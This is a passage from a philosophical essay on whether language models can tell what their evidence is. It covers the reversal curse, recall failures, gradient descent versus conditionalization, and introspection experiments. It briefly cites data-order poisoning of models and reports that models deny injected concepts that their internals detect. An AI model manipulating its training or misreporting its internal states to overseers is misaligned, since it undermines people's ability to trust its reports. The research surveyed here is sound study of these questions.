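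Similarly, in a test with real people, GPT-4 could name a parent of 79% of the celebrities but could identify the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names in a sentence may produce a claim that doesn't follow from the original. But if exactly one person directed the film, "Barrington directed it" and "its director was Barrington" are true in the same situations. They therefore express the same proposition, and no body of evidence can entail one without the other.

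The model's answers don't conform to this. Its answers about Barrington depend on whether its training included the sentence, but its answers about the film do not. The two sets of answers therefore partition the possible training histories differently, much as Llama-3.1-8B's predictions and estimates partitioned records of coin tosses differently.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) proposed training models on each text in both directions, with names kept intact, in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. Other methods hide parts of a sentence and train the model to restore them. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that this raised accuracy on reversed facts about fictional celebrities from nearly zero to 45% in one model and 86% in another. But accuracy fell back to zero if training never hid the name that the reversed question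 asked for.

This suggests that the remedies teach the model a second fact instead of a more flexible version of the first. Coda-Forno and colleagues found support for this in the model's activations, where a fact and its reverse remained far apart. They tested only for linear relationships between the two, so a nonlinear one is possible. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified model, in which training on one direction alone leaves the weights needed for the other at zero.

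*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that reversal failures persist even in diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words in any order instead of always predicting the next one. The paper distinguishes a fact that is *available* in a model from one that a given question can *reach*.

Reasoning before answering helps to some extent. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) taught Gemini 2.5 Flash new facts and then trained it to reason about them in writing. On questions that required combining two facts, the model did about as well as when it had all the facts in its context. On pure reversals, it improved by proposing candidates and checking each one, but it still did far worse than with the facts in context. The checking was unreliable, and no chain of other facts led to the answer.

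### Facts that a model stores but doesn't produce

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to test how common such failures are. They counted a fact as *encoded* if a model usually supplied it when given the article text leading up to it. They counted it as *known* only if the model usually answered all four questions about it correctly, two in the original direction and two reversed.

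GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, both since superseded, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall about a quarter to a third without reasoning and 11% to 12% with it. Models built for reasoning used it to recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded. So reasoning seems mainly to help models recall facts they have already encoded.

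Rare facts were harder to recall. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited pages and recalled 63.3% of the ones it had encoded. For the most visited pages, it encoded 99.5% and recalled 84.6% of those.

Most models did worse on reversed questions, but not when the questions were multiple-choice. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it. A simpler explanation is that a model given four bands can check where each played its first gig, which requires only the forward direction. Its success on multiple-choice questions therefore doesn't show that it stores the reverse.

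Recognition can be very good even when recall fails. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes questions on which a model ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate but did not produce it in 1,000 attempts.

A small hint is often enough to overcome the failure. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. But a hint is also evidence. Someone who knows only that the answer is a European capital could use "Bu" to narrow it to Bucharest or Budapest.

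To separate the two effects, Sok and colleagues compared correct first tokens with wrong ones that began the same type of answer and had been equally probable beforehand. The models continued the correct ones more confidently, which suggests they were drawing on something stored. The hint corrected some errors, and the models could also correct most of those by reasoning without a hint.

Whether a stored fact has the evidence role therefore depends on how we measure credence. Hofweber and colleagues' formula uses the model's answer to a yes-or-no question that names a candidate answer. By that measure, a fact the model can recognize affects its credences even if the model could never have produced the answer itself. If we instead measure credence by the probabilities of the model's answers to an open question, the same fact may have almost no effect.

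### Do stored facts count if evidence is knowledge?

If evidence is knowledge, as Williamson holds, a fact is part of a model's evidence only if the model knows it. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) adapts five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. One of them requires the model to believe everything that follows from the fact. By that standard, a model that has learned "A is B" but fails to infer "B is A" doesn't know the fact in either direction, so the fact isn't part of its evidence for any question.

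Fierro and colleagues interpret Williamson's own view as requiring that a fact be in the model's "knowledge bank" for the model to know it. In an extreme version, the whole model is the bank, and the model knows whatever it outputs. That version is too lenient to be Williamson's view, since models sometimes output falsehoods.

Calderon and colleagues' test is stricter than that but much easier to meet than full logical closure. Combined with Williamson's thesis, it implies that a model gains evidence just by reasoning, because it comes to know facts it could not recall before. In the formal picture used so far, a model that reasons makes better use of its evidence but does not gain any.

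We could avoid that result by treating models like people, who ordinarily count as knowing a name that is on the tip of their tongue. Stored facts would then be evidence even when the model can't produce them. But transparency would be hard to defend. A model might know where Oasis played its first gig without knowing that it knows, so positive access fails. If its training texts had been wrong, it might have been just as confident of a falsehood, and negative access would fail, as it does for the red wall.

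If evidence is instead what credences respond to, these cases don't refute transparency. A stored fact then counts as evidence only for the outputs it affects.

### Forgotten evidence

The training text affected the model's credences, but most of it is no longer recoverable. Gilbert Harman and Alvin Goldman discussed a similar problem about people, who rationally hold many beliefs whose original evidence they have forgotten.

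Ordinary conditionalization has trouble with forgetting because it makes certainty permanent. If C(p) = 1, then C(p | e) = 1 for any e with positive probability. In an example from Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, you learn that a fair coin landed heads and later forget it. It seems your credence in heads should go back to about 1/2, but conditionalization requires it to stay at 1. In *Bayesian Epistemology and Having Evidence*, Dunn (2010) also concludes that the rule needs modifying if agents can lose evidence.

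The usual alternative starts from an ur-prior, a hypothetical credence function u that precedes all evidence. At any time, the agent's credences should be

C(p) = u(p | E),

where E is her total evidence at that time. This rule also corrects earlier mistakes. If she responded badly to some evidence last year, ordinary conditionalization builds on the mistake, while ur-prior conditionalization goes back to u and starts again.

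The rule's result now depends on what E includes. If E is *cumulative*, it contains everything the agent has ever learned, including how the forgotten coin landed. If E contains only her *current* evidence, Meacham explains, the rule lets her credence in heads return to 1/2.

For a language model, cumulative evidence would include all 15 trillion training tokens. The model can't meet that standard, because its weights don't distinguish this training set from countless others. But if E contains only the context window, and u precedes all training, then a question whose answer is Tereshkova gives the model no grounds for naming her. A model that followed this rule would have to discard almost everything it had learned.

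One response is to treat the belief as evidence for itself. *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (Schwarz 2025) discusses a case in which a biologist tells you that frogs have three livers, and years later you remember the claim but not the conversation. Schwarz reports Kevin McCain's reply that if you generally form beliefs about anatomy on good evidence, having this belief suggests that you once had evidence for it. A model's inclination to answer "Tereshkova" could be evidence in the same way, but only if the model has some information about its own inclinations and about how reliable training is.

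Schwarz argues instead that rational belief need not match present evidence. Suppose you make an exact duplicate of yourself. Once it is switched on, everything you seem to remember is compatible with your being the duplicate. If you then give each possibility a credence of 1/2, someone can make you lose money. On Monday, before the duplicate is switched on, you pay $0.90 for a ticket worth $1 if you ever went to school. On Saturday, after it is switched on, you are no longer sure that you did, and you sell the ticket back for $0.60. You knew the duplicate was coming, so nothing you learned gave you a reason to change your mind. Schwarz concludes that you should keep your earlier belief.

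Some philosophers, including Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss, hold that what it is rational for an agent to believe depends only on her present mental state. They ask why a past credence, which she may not even remember, should constrain what she believes now. Schwarz replies that conditionalization is a constraint on how one state should develop into the next, and a process can satisfy it without the agent having to recall an old credence and revise it. This reply seems well suited to a neural network, because its developers design the training process, and that process can be a good one even if the finished model keeps no copy of the training data.

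Another of Schwarz's cases shows why we can't preserve the match between belief and evidence by counting the past itself as evidence, so that genuine memories count and false ones don't. A treasure is in a red, green or blue chest, with equal probability. You see inside the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If you find the treasure, someone resets you overnight to the state you would have been in if that chest had been empty. By Wednesday you are in the same state wherever the treasure is.

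If only genuine memories are evidence, your evidence on Wednesday is

- {blue} if the treasure is in the blue chest;
- {red, blue} if it is in the red chest;
- {green, blue} if it is in the green chest.

These sets overlap, so transparency fails. Your credence in blue should also rise from 1/3 whatever happens, to 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the others. Salow found the same defect in externalism. Schwarz thinks you should stay at 1/3 for each chest, because your state on Wednesday can't depend on what you saw.

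The counting argument puts a language model in a similar position. Many training histories lead to the same weights, so the model's present credences can't depend on which of them actually happened. The training text was evidence while the model was training on it, but now the most that could serve as evidence is the proposition that the model had one of the histories that lead to its weights.

### Why gradient descent isn't conditionalization

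If training were conditionalization, the weights would at least encode the right posterior for the training text. A model with one weight is enough to show that they need not. Let the weight θ be the model's probability of heads, and let x be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Gradient descent on the squared error (x − θ)²/2, with step size η, changes θ to

θ + η(x − θ).

Suppose θ starts at 0.5 and η is 0.5. After heads and then tails, θ goes to 0.75 and then 0.375. After tails and then heads, it goes to 0.25 and then 0.625. An agent who starts with every bias equally likely and conditionalizes gives heads a probability of 1/2 in both cases, because the order of independent tosses doesn't matter.

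Repeated data is also a problem. Conditionalizing on the same toss twice has the same effect as doing it once, but gradient descent updates the model the second time as if the toss were new. If the model sees a single heads twice, θ rises to 0.75 and then to 0.875. Developers often train a model on the same data several times.

A better step size can fix the first problem. If the step for the nth toss is 1/(n + 2), θ equals the Bayesian estimate after every toss, whatever the order of the tosses. The second problem remains, because a toss that is processed twice still counts as two tosses.

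Large models are clearly sensitive to the order of their training data. *Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) cites findings that the order of training can determine whether a model is able to combine two facts, and that an attacker can manipulate a model just by reordering its data. The reversal curse is another departure from conditionalization, since learning a proposition should raise the probability of everything it entails. Later training can also erase what earlier training taught, whereas under conditionalization a proposition that has become certain stays certain.

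A trained network can still update well on its context. Training produces the rule by which the network responds to new text, and that rule can be much closer to conditionalization than training itself is.

### Training on its own outputs

Developers increasingly train models on text that models have written. An ideal agent learns nothing about the outside world from her own random choice of words, and this doesn't change if the words become training data.

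But gradient descent changes the weights anyway. Suppose the one-weight model has θ = 0.7 and trains on a toss it generated itself, with η = 0.1. With probability 0.7 it generates heads and θ rises to 0.73, and with probability 0.3 it generates tails and θ falls to 0.63. The average is still 0.7, so no single step is biased. Over many rounds, however, θ drifts close to 0 or 1, where the model generates the same result almost every time. The model becomes practically certain of heads (with probability 0.7) or of tails (with probability 0.3), although it has received no evidence about the coin.

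Selection can make such training informative. If someone keeps only the outputs that agree with a record of the real coin, the selection carries information from the record. Chaudhry and colleagues selected outputs this way when preparing examples of reasoning for their own model. They gave a second model the correct answers, had it write the examples, and discarded any that reached a wrong conclusion. They then rewarded their own model for answering correctly. The new evidence came from the answer key, not from the text the models wrote.

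Training can also remove the distinction between a guess and a report. While a guess is in the context window, a label can identify it as the model's own. After training on the guess, the model may just be more likely to repeat it.

### Can a model tell when or where it learned something?

Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the small model Llama-3.2-1B in six stages, each about a different group of people. They replaced the people's names with meaningless strings so that the model could not use information from its earlier training. A simple probe of the activations then classified names as coming from the first or last stage with about 90% accuracy, even for names the probe had not been trained on.

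The model could also use this information. After a two-stage version of the experiment, they trained the model to report the stage in which it had learned a name, and it answered correctly about 80% of the time on names left out of that extra training. The signal mostly remained when they controlled for the model's confidence, so confidence alone doesn't explain it. When they repeated the data from an earlier stage, its names moved to the "most recent" end of the scale, so the signal isn't a record of when the model first encountered a name.

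The trace for single examples was much weaker. When both stages covered the same people but asked different questions about them, probes identified a question's stage only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This trace disappeared after further training on a mixture of all the data. The trace for names also shrank, but probe accuracy stayed at 60% or slightly above. The experiments used small models and artificial data, and nobody has shown that models use such information without special training.

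There is less evidence about sources than about timing. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite earlier work in which activations sometimes reflected how reliable a source had been. This would help a model weigh a claim, but it would not identify where the claim came from.

The difference matters when a source turns out to be unreliable. Suppose you learn that the biologist who told you about frogs was a fraud. If you remember that the claim came from her, you can withdraw it. Ur-prior conditionalization on cumulative evidence would have you withdraw it even if you had forgotten, because E still contains the conversation. A model that has kept the claim but lost its source can't connect the two. It could read in its context that the biologist was a fraud and remain just as confident about the frogs, unless the context also stated what she had claimed.

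## Can a model tell what its evidence is?

A model that has kept a claim about frogs but lost the claim's source can't report its original evidence for it, but its present evidence may still be transparent. If we define a model's evidence by an internal state that the situation fully determines, that evidence is transparent whatever the model believes about it, even if the model has no beliefs about it.

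### Ascribed and represented transparency

We can call this *ascribed* transparency, because an observer ascribes the evidence to the system, as engineers do when they define a processor's knowledge by its local state. *Represented* transparency requires the model to have accurate credences about its own evidence, so if its total evidence is e, it must be confident that its total evidence is e. A thermometer can have only ascribed transparency.

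No output from a model could count against ascribed transparency. Suppose a model's context includes the sentence "The museum closes on 4 May", and the model is in a state that only contexts with that date produce. If its output then includes a denial that it has any information about the date, the evidence we ascribe to it still entails that it has that evidence. The denial shows only that the model doesn't believe everything its evidence entails. It does count against represented transparency, which is a claim about what the model believes.

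Probing a model's activations is less direct than asking the model, because the information a probe finds may play no part in the model's beliefs. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested both methods in the same experiment. They added a vector to a model's activations for one of nine numbered sentences as it read them, then asked it which sentence they had chosen. When OLMo 3 32B had been trained on 8.4 billion tokens, a linear probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model's answers 89.6%.

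The probe scored 37.2% even on the network before training, when its weights were random and it presumably had no beliefs. The trained model did succeed, but its success depended on the set-up. When Rubin and colleagues added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the model's accuracy was only 37.7%.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Most of the relevant experiments are about introspection, roughly the ability to learn about one's own mind by looking inward. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a model with this ability should predict its own behaviour better than another model can, even if the other model was trained on the same examples of that behaviour. They trained both models on the correct answers to questions such as what the second character of the first model's response to a given prompt would be.

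Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. More examples didn't close the gap. Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o further to change its behaviour. Its predictions matched the new behaviour more often than the old (35.4% against 21.7%), although it hadn't been trained to predict the new behaviour.

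*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that such an advantage could come from inherent differences between the two models, such as differences in training data. Each model may simply be the best available simulator of itself. Binder and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism, in which the model works out what it would say and then reads off the second character. This would explain why the models failed when the response was longer, as when they had to predict the protagonist's name in a story they would write.

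Self-prediction could in principle reveal a model's evidence. If a model could predict its credences in every context, it could work out which contexts it responds to in the same way, and so which partition its credences follow. In the closest test in *Looking Inward*, models predicted whether a hint, or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", would influence a model's answer. Llama predicted this correctly for itself 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o predicted it for Llama 76.5% of the time, so the self-prediction advantage found on other questions disappeared here.

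### Detecting an injected concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic tested introspection by changing a model's activations. To get a vector for bread, for example, he recorded the activations for a prompt about bread and subtracted the average for prompts about other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the ordinary Claude models claimed to detect one.

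Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report. It must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. That dependence must not run through the model's earlier output, so he counted only answers that reported an injection before mentioning the injected word. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state, instead of just expressing the state. This last requirement is the closest to represented transparency, and he has only indirect evidence that models meet it. A model can have an impulse to say "bread" without representing that it has the impulse, just as it can have p as evidence without representing that it does.

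Detecting a change is also easier than identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections at the best layer, but named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. Of the wrong concepts it named, 74.8% were "apple". A model like this can detect that something is unusual but not identify it, whereas transparency requires evidence to settle exactly what the evidence is.

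Some models also have more information than they report. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters usually denied that anyone had injected a concept, although its intermediate layers contained clear signs of detection. Giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false positives. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the denials in Gemma 3 27B to features that produce "no" by default. Injections activate earlier features, which suppress this default. Removing an activation direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%.

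Those rates show why few false positives are not enough. Suppose half of all trials include an injection.

| Gemma 3 27B | Chance of an injection after "yes" | Chance of no injection after "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 100% | 53% |
| Refusal direction removed | 90% | 72% |

If we treat the injection as artificial evidence, the unmodified model does badly on positive access, because it usually fails to report the evidence when it has it. Its "no" is therefore hardly more reliable than a coin toss, even though it seems to do perfectly on negative access by never reporting the evidence when it lacks it. A model that always answered "no" would do equally well on negative access.

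The results also vary widely between experiments. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) asked eight open-weight models whether anyone had altered their computation, and none did better than chance. Its stricter controls included random changes with a similar impact and an observer that saw only the model's output. Here too, information about the alterations was present inside the models.

### Passing the tests by reading the input

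A model may be able to answer questions about its internal states without consulting them. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined Lindsey's test with an extra condition, in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. When "injected thought" and "no intervention" were the only options, Llama 3.1 70B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but it also classified some of the altered prompts as injected thoughts. When the models could also choose "textual manipulation", neither Llama nor Gemma 3 27B could reliably tell the altered prompts from the altered activations. Both models may have been detecting anything unusual, whether it was in the prompt or the activations.

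Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments in which a model predicts labels derived from its own activations. In one, the labels came from a probe trained to recognize unethical actions, so a model could do well just by judging the ethics of each sentence. They then shuffled the probe's training labels, so that the probe still measured something in the activations but no longer tracked ethics. The models' accuracy fell close to what they would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

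If a model's evidence is the text in its context window, the model should find out what its evidence is by reading that text, and it doesn't matter for transparency that another model could do the same. But if its evidence is whatever its credences respond to, reading the text is not enough, because the text doesn't show which passages affected its credences.

Singh and colleagues also argue that a report can depend on information found only in the activations without being introspective. Everything a network does depends on its activations, and nobody thinks a model introspects when it classifies the sentiment of a film review. They reserve "introspection" for a second-order process, meaning a computation about another of the system's computations. Represented transparency requires accurate credences about the evidence, but no particular mechanism for arriving at them.

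### Context or memory?

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, came closer to asking models about their evidence. They gave four models a one-sentence document and a question, then asked whether the answer came from the document or the model's own knowledge. A model that had read "The capital of France is Tokyo" would answer "Tokyo" and name the document as its source, while one that had read an irrelevant sentence would answer "Paris" and name its own knowledge.

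They kept only the runs in which the answer and the report were both as expected, so their results don't measure how often models get the source right. The results do show what the reports depend on. Deleting the document's vectors from the cache after the answer, or replacing them with another document's, never changed the report. Copying in the cached vectors for the question and answer from another run with the same question and answer but a different document changed it every time. The models therefore decide where the answer came from by using a trace they left in the cache while answering, not by rereading the document.

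A model's report about the evidence for a past answer should stay the same if the document it used is later deleted. But if a trace is copied from another run in which the model answered from its own knowledge, the model could report that it did so in this run too, even though it had read a document that gave the answer. When two histories leave the same trace, the report can't show which one happened.

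The trace might record that a relevant document was available, or that the model used it. In these runs the two went together, because the models were told to use any relevant document and did. The difference matters here because availability is relevant if evidence is the text, while use is relevant if evidence is whatever credences respond to. When Afendulev and colleagues added the direction associated with the trace while the model was still answering, 51% to 85% of answers switched to the other source. That connects the trace with use, but they leave open which of the two it records. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) also warns that a direction that can control a model's choice of source may not be what the unedited model uses to choose.

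A model could also guess which source prevailed. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which models predicted how strongly their own activations favoured a remembered fact over a false one in the context. With three categories to choose from, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. A simple classifier given only the names (France and Rome, for example) scored 50% and 57%. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on how common the names are.

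Models can also confuse their own words with the user's. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) had six models complete word pairs, some with a word supplied by the user and some with their own. When asked about the source within the same trial, the models always recognized their own words. When asked after a whole block of pairs, they correctly attributed 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own, or about 57% overall. Telling them after each answer whether they were right brought both figures to about 57%, which removed the bias towards answering "the user" but didn't make the models better at telling the sources apart. After the delay, their confidence no longer predicted whether they were right.

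None of these experiments involves asking a model which of several passages it relied on. To check such an answer, an experimenter would have to remove passages and see whether the model's credences changed. Afendulev and colleagues mention a method called ContextCite, which estimates each part's contribution in this way. But if two passages each state the closing date, removing either one may change nothing, because the model can still get the date from the other. The experimenter therefore also has to remove both together.

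### Missing knowledge and calibration

A model can also report that it lacks the information a question asks for. Binder and colleagues discuss research in which models predict whether they will answer a factual question correctly before they answer it. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues studied models at the level of GPT-3. They compared such predictions with those of other models and found mixed but generally positive evidence that a model has an advantage in predicting its own knowledge.

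Lindsey cites an earlier case study in which a model seemed to use separate mechanisms to judge whether a name was familiar and to retrieve facts about it. If so, a model could recognize a scientist's name and wrongly conclude that it knows where she was born. It would then believe that it has evidence it lacks, which is a failure of represented negative access. A model can also be wrong when it reports that it doesn't know something, since models often store facts that they can't recall without a hint.

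A model can be calibrated without assessing what evidence it has in a particular case, though people sometimes take calibration as a sign that a model knows what it knows. A model is calibrated if the claims it gives a credence of 0.8 are true 80% of the time, and likewise for other credences. It can achieve this from features of the questions alone. If it has learned that its answers about capital cities are usually right and its answers about medieval treaties usually wrong, it can set its confidence by topic. Singh and colleagues cite Stephen Fleming and Hakwan Lau's point that people's confidence, too, can track accuracy without any second-order monitoring.

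The unmarked clock shows that an observer can be perfectly calibrated and still be unsure what her evidence is. Suppose she gives a credence of 1/3 to each of the three positions her evidence leaves open. Exactly one is correct, so claims to which she gives 1/3 are true a third of the time, and she is perfectly calibrated about the hand. Yet, as Williamson calculated, the probability on her evidence that she has that evidence is only 1/3.

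### What makes a self-report introspective?

Philosophers disagree about how much a self-report needs to count as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose that the report must accurately describe an internal state or mechanism that helps cause it. When they asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. It couldn't have done so, and they conclude that it was imitating human writers. But they accept as introspection a case in which Gemini correctly judged that its temperature setting was low, because the setting affected the style of its text and the style led to the judgement.

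*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) replies that introspection should give a model better access to its states than outsiders have. In its tests, models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models judged it. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), models that had to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting.

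A related "lightweight" account counts a system as introspecting if it represents its own mental states in a way that lets it use them to guide its behaviour. Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, raises three objections to applying it to language models:

- Introspection needs a subject that persists over time, and current models lack the necessary psychological continuity.
- People who introspect can't be wrong about whose state they are describing. Models' self-reports rest on public text that could equally support a judgement about another system.
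- The account doesn't distinguish introspection from the self-regulation found in many complex systems.

The causal criterion fits positive access fairly well. A closing date in the text can cause the model to report that it has the date. But positive access covers everything the evidence entails, so a few accurate reports don't establish it. The criterion is harder to apply to negative access, because a missing passage can't cause a report in the way a passage can. The model needs a default answer of "I don't have that", which a relevant passage would have overridden, like the default "no" in Gemma. Neither access principle requires privileged access, since both concern what the evidence entails, not who else could work it out.

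Zakharova's first objection does little to weaken the access principles, which concern an agent's evidence at a single moment. It matters more for reports about earlier answers. The second objection has some experimental support. When Lindsey put the word "bread" into Claude's turn, Claude disowned it as an accident. When he also injected the bread vector into the activations before that word, Claude accepted the word as intended, and so was wrong about who had produced it. A model could make the same mistake about evidence by treating a transcript of another system's conversation as a record of what it was told itself, or by mistaking that system's ignorance for its own. The third objection seems correct, and it is the reason for separating ascribed from represented transparency. A thermostat, for example, regulates itself by its own state without believing anything about that state.

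### How to test positive and negative access

To test whether a model can tell what its evidence is, we first have to define what counts as its evidence, because the correct answers depend on that definition. This applies, for example, when we ask a model whether it has evidence about the museum's closing date.

| Situation | Correct answer if evidence is the text | Correct answer if evidence is what credences respond to |
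|---|---|---|
| The text gives the date, and the model's credences respond to it | Yes | Yes |
| The text gives the date, but the model overlooks it entirely | Yes | No |
| The text doesn't give the date, but the model learned it in training | No | Yes, if we compare different training histories |
| The model has the date from neither source | No | No |

To test positive access, an experimenter would take the situations where the correct answer is "yes" and measure the model's credence that it has the evidence. The credence should be close to 1. To test negative access, she would do the same for the situations where the correct answer is "no", and the credence should be close to 0. She has to report the two results separately, since a model that gives the same answer every time would pass one of the tests. She would also need to repeat both tests with many propositions, because each principle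 is a claim about all propositions.

In the second and fourth situations, whether the model can pass both tests can depend on how evidence is defined. If the model overlooks the date entirely and the contexts are otherwise alike, it must give the same answer in both. If evidence is the text, one of those answers is wrong, so the model fails one of the tests however well it introspects. If evidence is what the model's credences respond to, "no" is correct in both situations and the model can pass. An outsider who saw only the text would have trouble doing as well, because the text looks as if it should have informed the model.

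A model might correctly name its evidence out of a verbal habit that has no effect on its other judgments. To check, the experimenter could have the model answer a question from one of two passages, ask which one it used, and then tell it that one of them is forged. If the model has a belief about its evidence, its confidence in the answer should fall much more when the forged passage is the one it named.

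## How should a system update when it cannot tell what its evidence is?

A model that can't tell which of two passages it relied on still has some credence in its answer. Conditionalization bases that credence on the model's evidence, whether or not the model can identify it. But the main arguments for conditionalization assume that the possible bodies of evidence form a partition. When those bodies of evidence overlap, the same arguments can count against the rule.

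### What a partition secures

Greaves and Wallace's argument compares plans by their expected accuracy. A common measure of inaccuracy is the Brier penalty, which is (1 − x)² for a credence of x in a truth and x² for a credence of x in a falsehood. Suppose an agent will learn which cell of a partition is true, and p has probability q given that cell. The expected penalty for a credence of x in p is then

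q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = (x − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when x = q. So in each cell, her best credence in p is her earlier credence conditional on that cell. Isaacs and Russell restate the result for every "strictly proper" measure, meaning one by which each probability function expects itself to be more accurate than any other. Without the restriction to plans that prescribe the same credences throughout a cell, the best plan would be to become certain of every truth.

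David Lewis argued from bets instead. A Dutch book is a series of bets that an agent would accept one at a time, but that together could lose her money and can't win her any. In *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, Gallow explains how Lewis's bets work. Suppose an agent in the three cups case is about to lift cup 1. If it is empty, conditionalization gives cup 2 a credence of 1/2, but she plans to adopt 0.7.

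1. Before she looks, a bookmaker pays her $0.50 for a ticket that pays $1 if the ball is under cup 2. They agree to cancel the sale if the ball is under cup 1.
2. If cup 1 is empty, the bookmaker sells her an identical ticket for $0.70, which she now considers a fair price.

The tickets cancel out, so she loses $0.20 if cup 1 is empty and otherwise breaks even. If she planned a credence below 1/2, the bookmaker could make both trades in the other direction. The strategy works because the first sale is called off whenever she does not learn that cup 1 is empty. If cup 1 could be empty without her learning it, the bookmaker might make the first trade but not the second, and she could win.

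Conditionalizing on a partition also satisfies Bas van Fraassen's *reflection* principle, which requires an agent's present credence to equal her expected future credence. Before the agent lifts cup 1, her credence in cup 2 is 1/3. If she plans to conditionalize, that credence has a 1/3 chance of falling to 0 and a 2/3 chance of rising to 1/2, so its expected value is still 1/3.

Fukuda (2019) proves a converse in *On the Consistency among Prior, Posteriors, and Information Sets*. Suppose an agent satisfies reflection, is certain of whatever her information entails, and has information that settles what her own credences are. Then her possible bodies of information form a partition (ignoring situations with zero probability), and she updates by conditionalizing on the true one. So an agent who satisfies reflection without a partition must fail one of the other conditions, for example by being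 unsure of her own credences.

### Self-delusion and certain loss

The search tool that always names an empty box other than box 1 shows what can go wrong when evidence overlaps. Gallow uses a case with the same structure to extend Salow's argument about wishful thinking. Someone has credence 1/3 that she is popular and would like that credence to be higher. A friend who knows the truth puts a ball in box 1 if she is popular, and otherwise tosses a coin to decide whether to put it in box 2 or box 3. The friend then names an empty box, but never box 1.

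As with the search tool, if she conditionalizes on the content of the report, her credence in box 1, and so in her popularity, rises to 1/2 whichever box the friend names. Each repetition doubles the odds, so her credence rises to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9. She can become as confident as she likes without learning anything about her popularity.

She can also lose money for certain. She would sell a $1 ticket on box 1 for about $0.33 before the friend speaks and buy it back for $0.50 afterwards, whichever box the friend named. The bookmaker needs no information that she lacks, because both reports lead to the same price.

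Overlap doesn't always have this effect. In the version of Gallow's three cups case where the agent may fail to peek, several of her seven possible bodies of evidence overlap, but a conditionalizer still satisfies reflection with the probabilities Gallow chooses.

In the abstract of a talk to the Jowett Society (2018), a philosophical society in Oxford, Nilanjan Das states that an updating plan is safe from Dutch books over time if and only if it is both *transparent* and *reflective*. Roughly, an agent with a transparent plan is certain of exactly what evidence she has, and an agent with a reflective plan can never carry out an inquiry that she knows will raise her credence in some proposition. Das argues that externalists must accept that conditionalization violates at least one of these conditions in some possible situations.

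Gallow also argues that an agent who wants to avoid Dutch books has to consider what she might have learned instead, while ordinary conditionalization considers only what she did learn. Gallow's example uses coloured shapes, but it also works with boxes. If the friend's only task is to report whether box 3 is empty, the possible reports form a partition, and "Box 3 is empty" should raise the agent's credence in box 1 from 1/3 to 1/2. But if the friend might have named box 2 instead, an agent whose credence in box 1 would rise whichever box was named is exposed to a certain loss.

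### Conditionalizing on having the evidence

Matthias Hild and Miriam Schoenfield recommend auto-epistemic conditionalization, which leaves the credence in box 1 at 1/3. The agent then always conditionalizes on a member of a partition, so the standard accuracy and Dutch book arguments both apply. Schoenfield shows that no other function from total evidence to credences has higher expected accuracy, and Hild shows that no other such plan avoids Dutch books.

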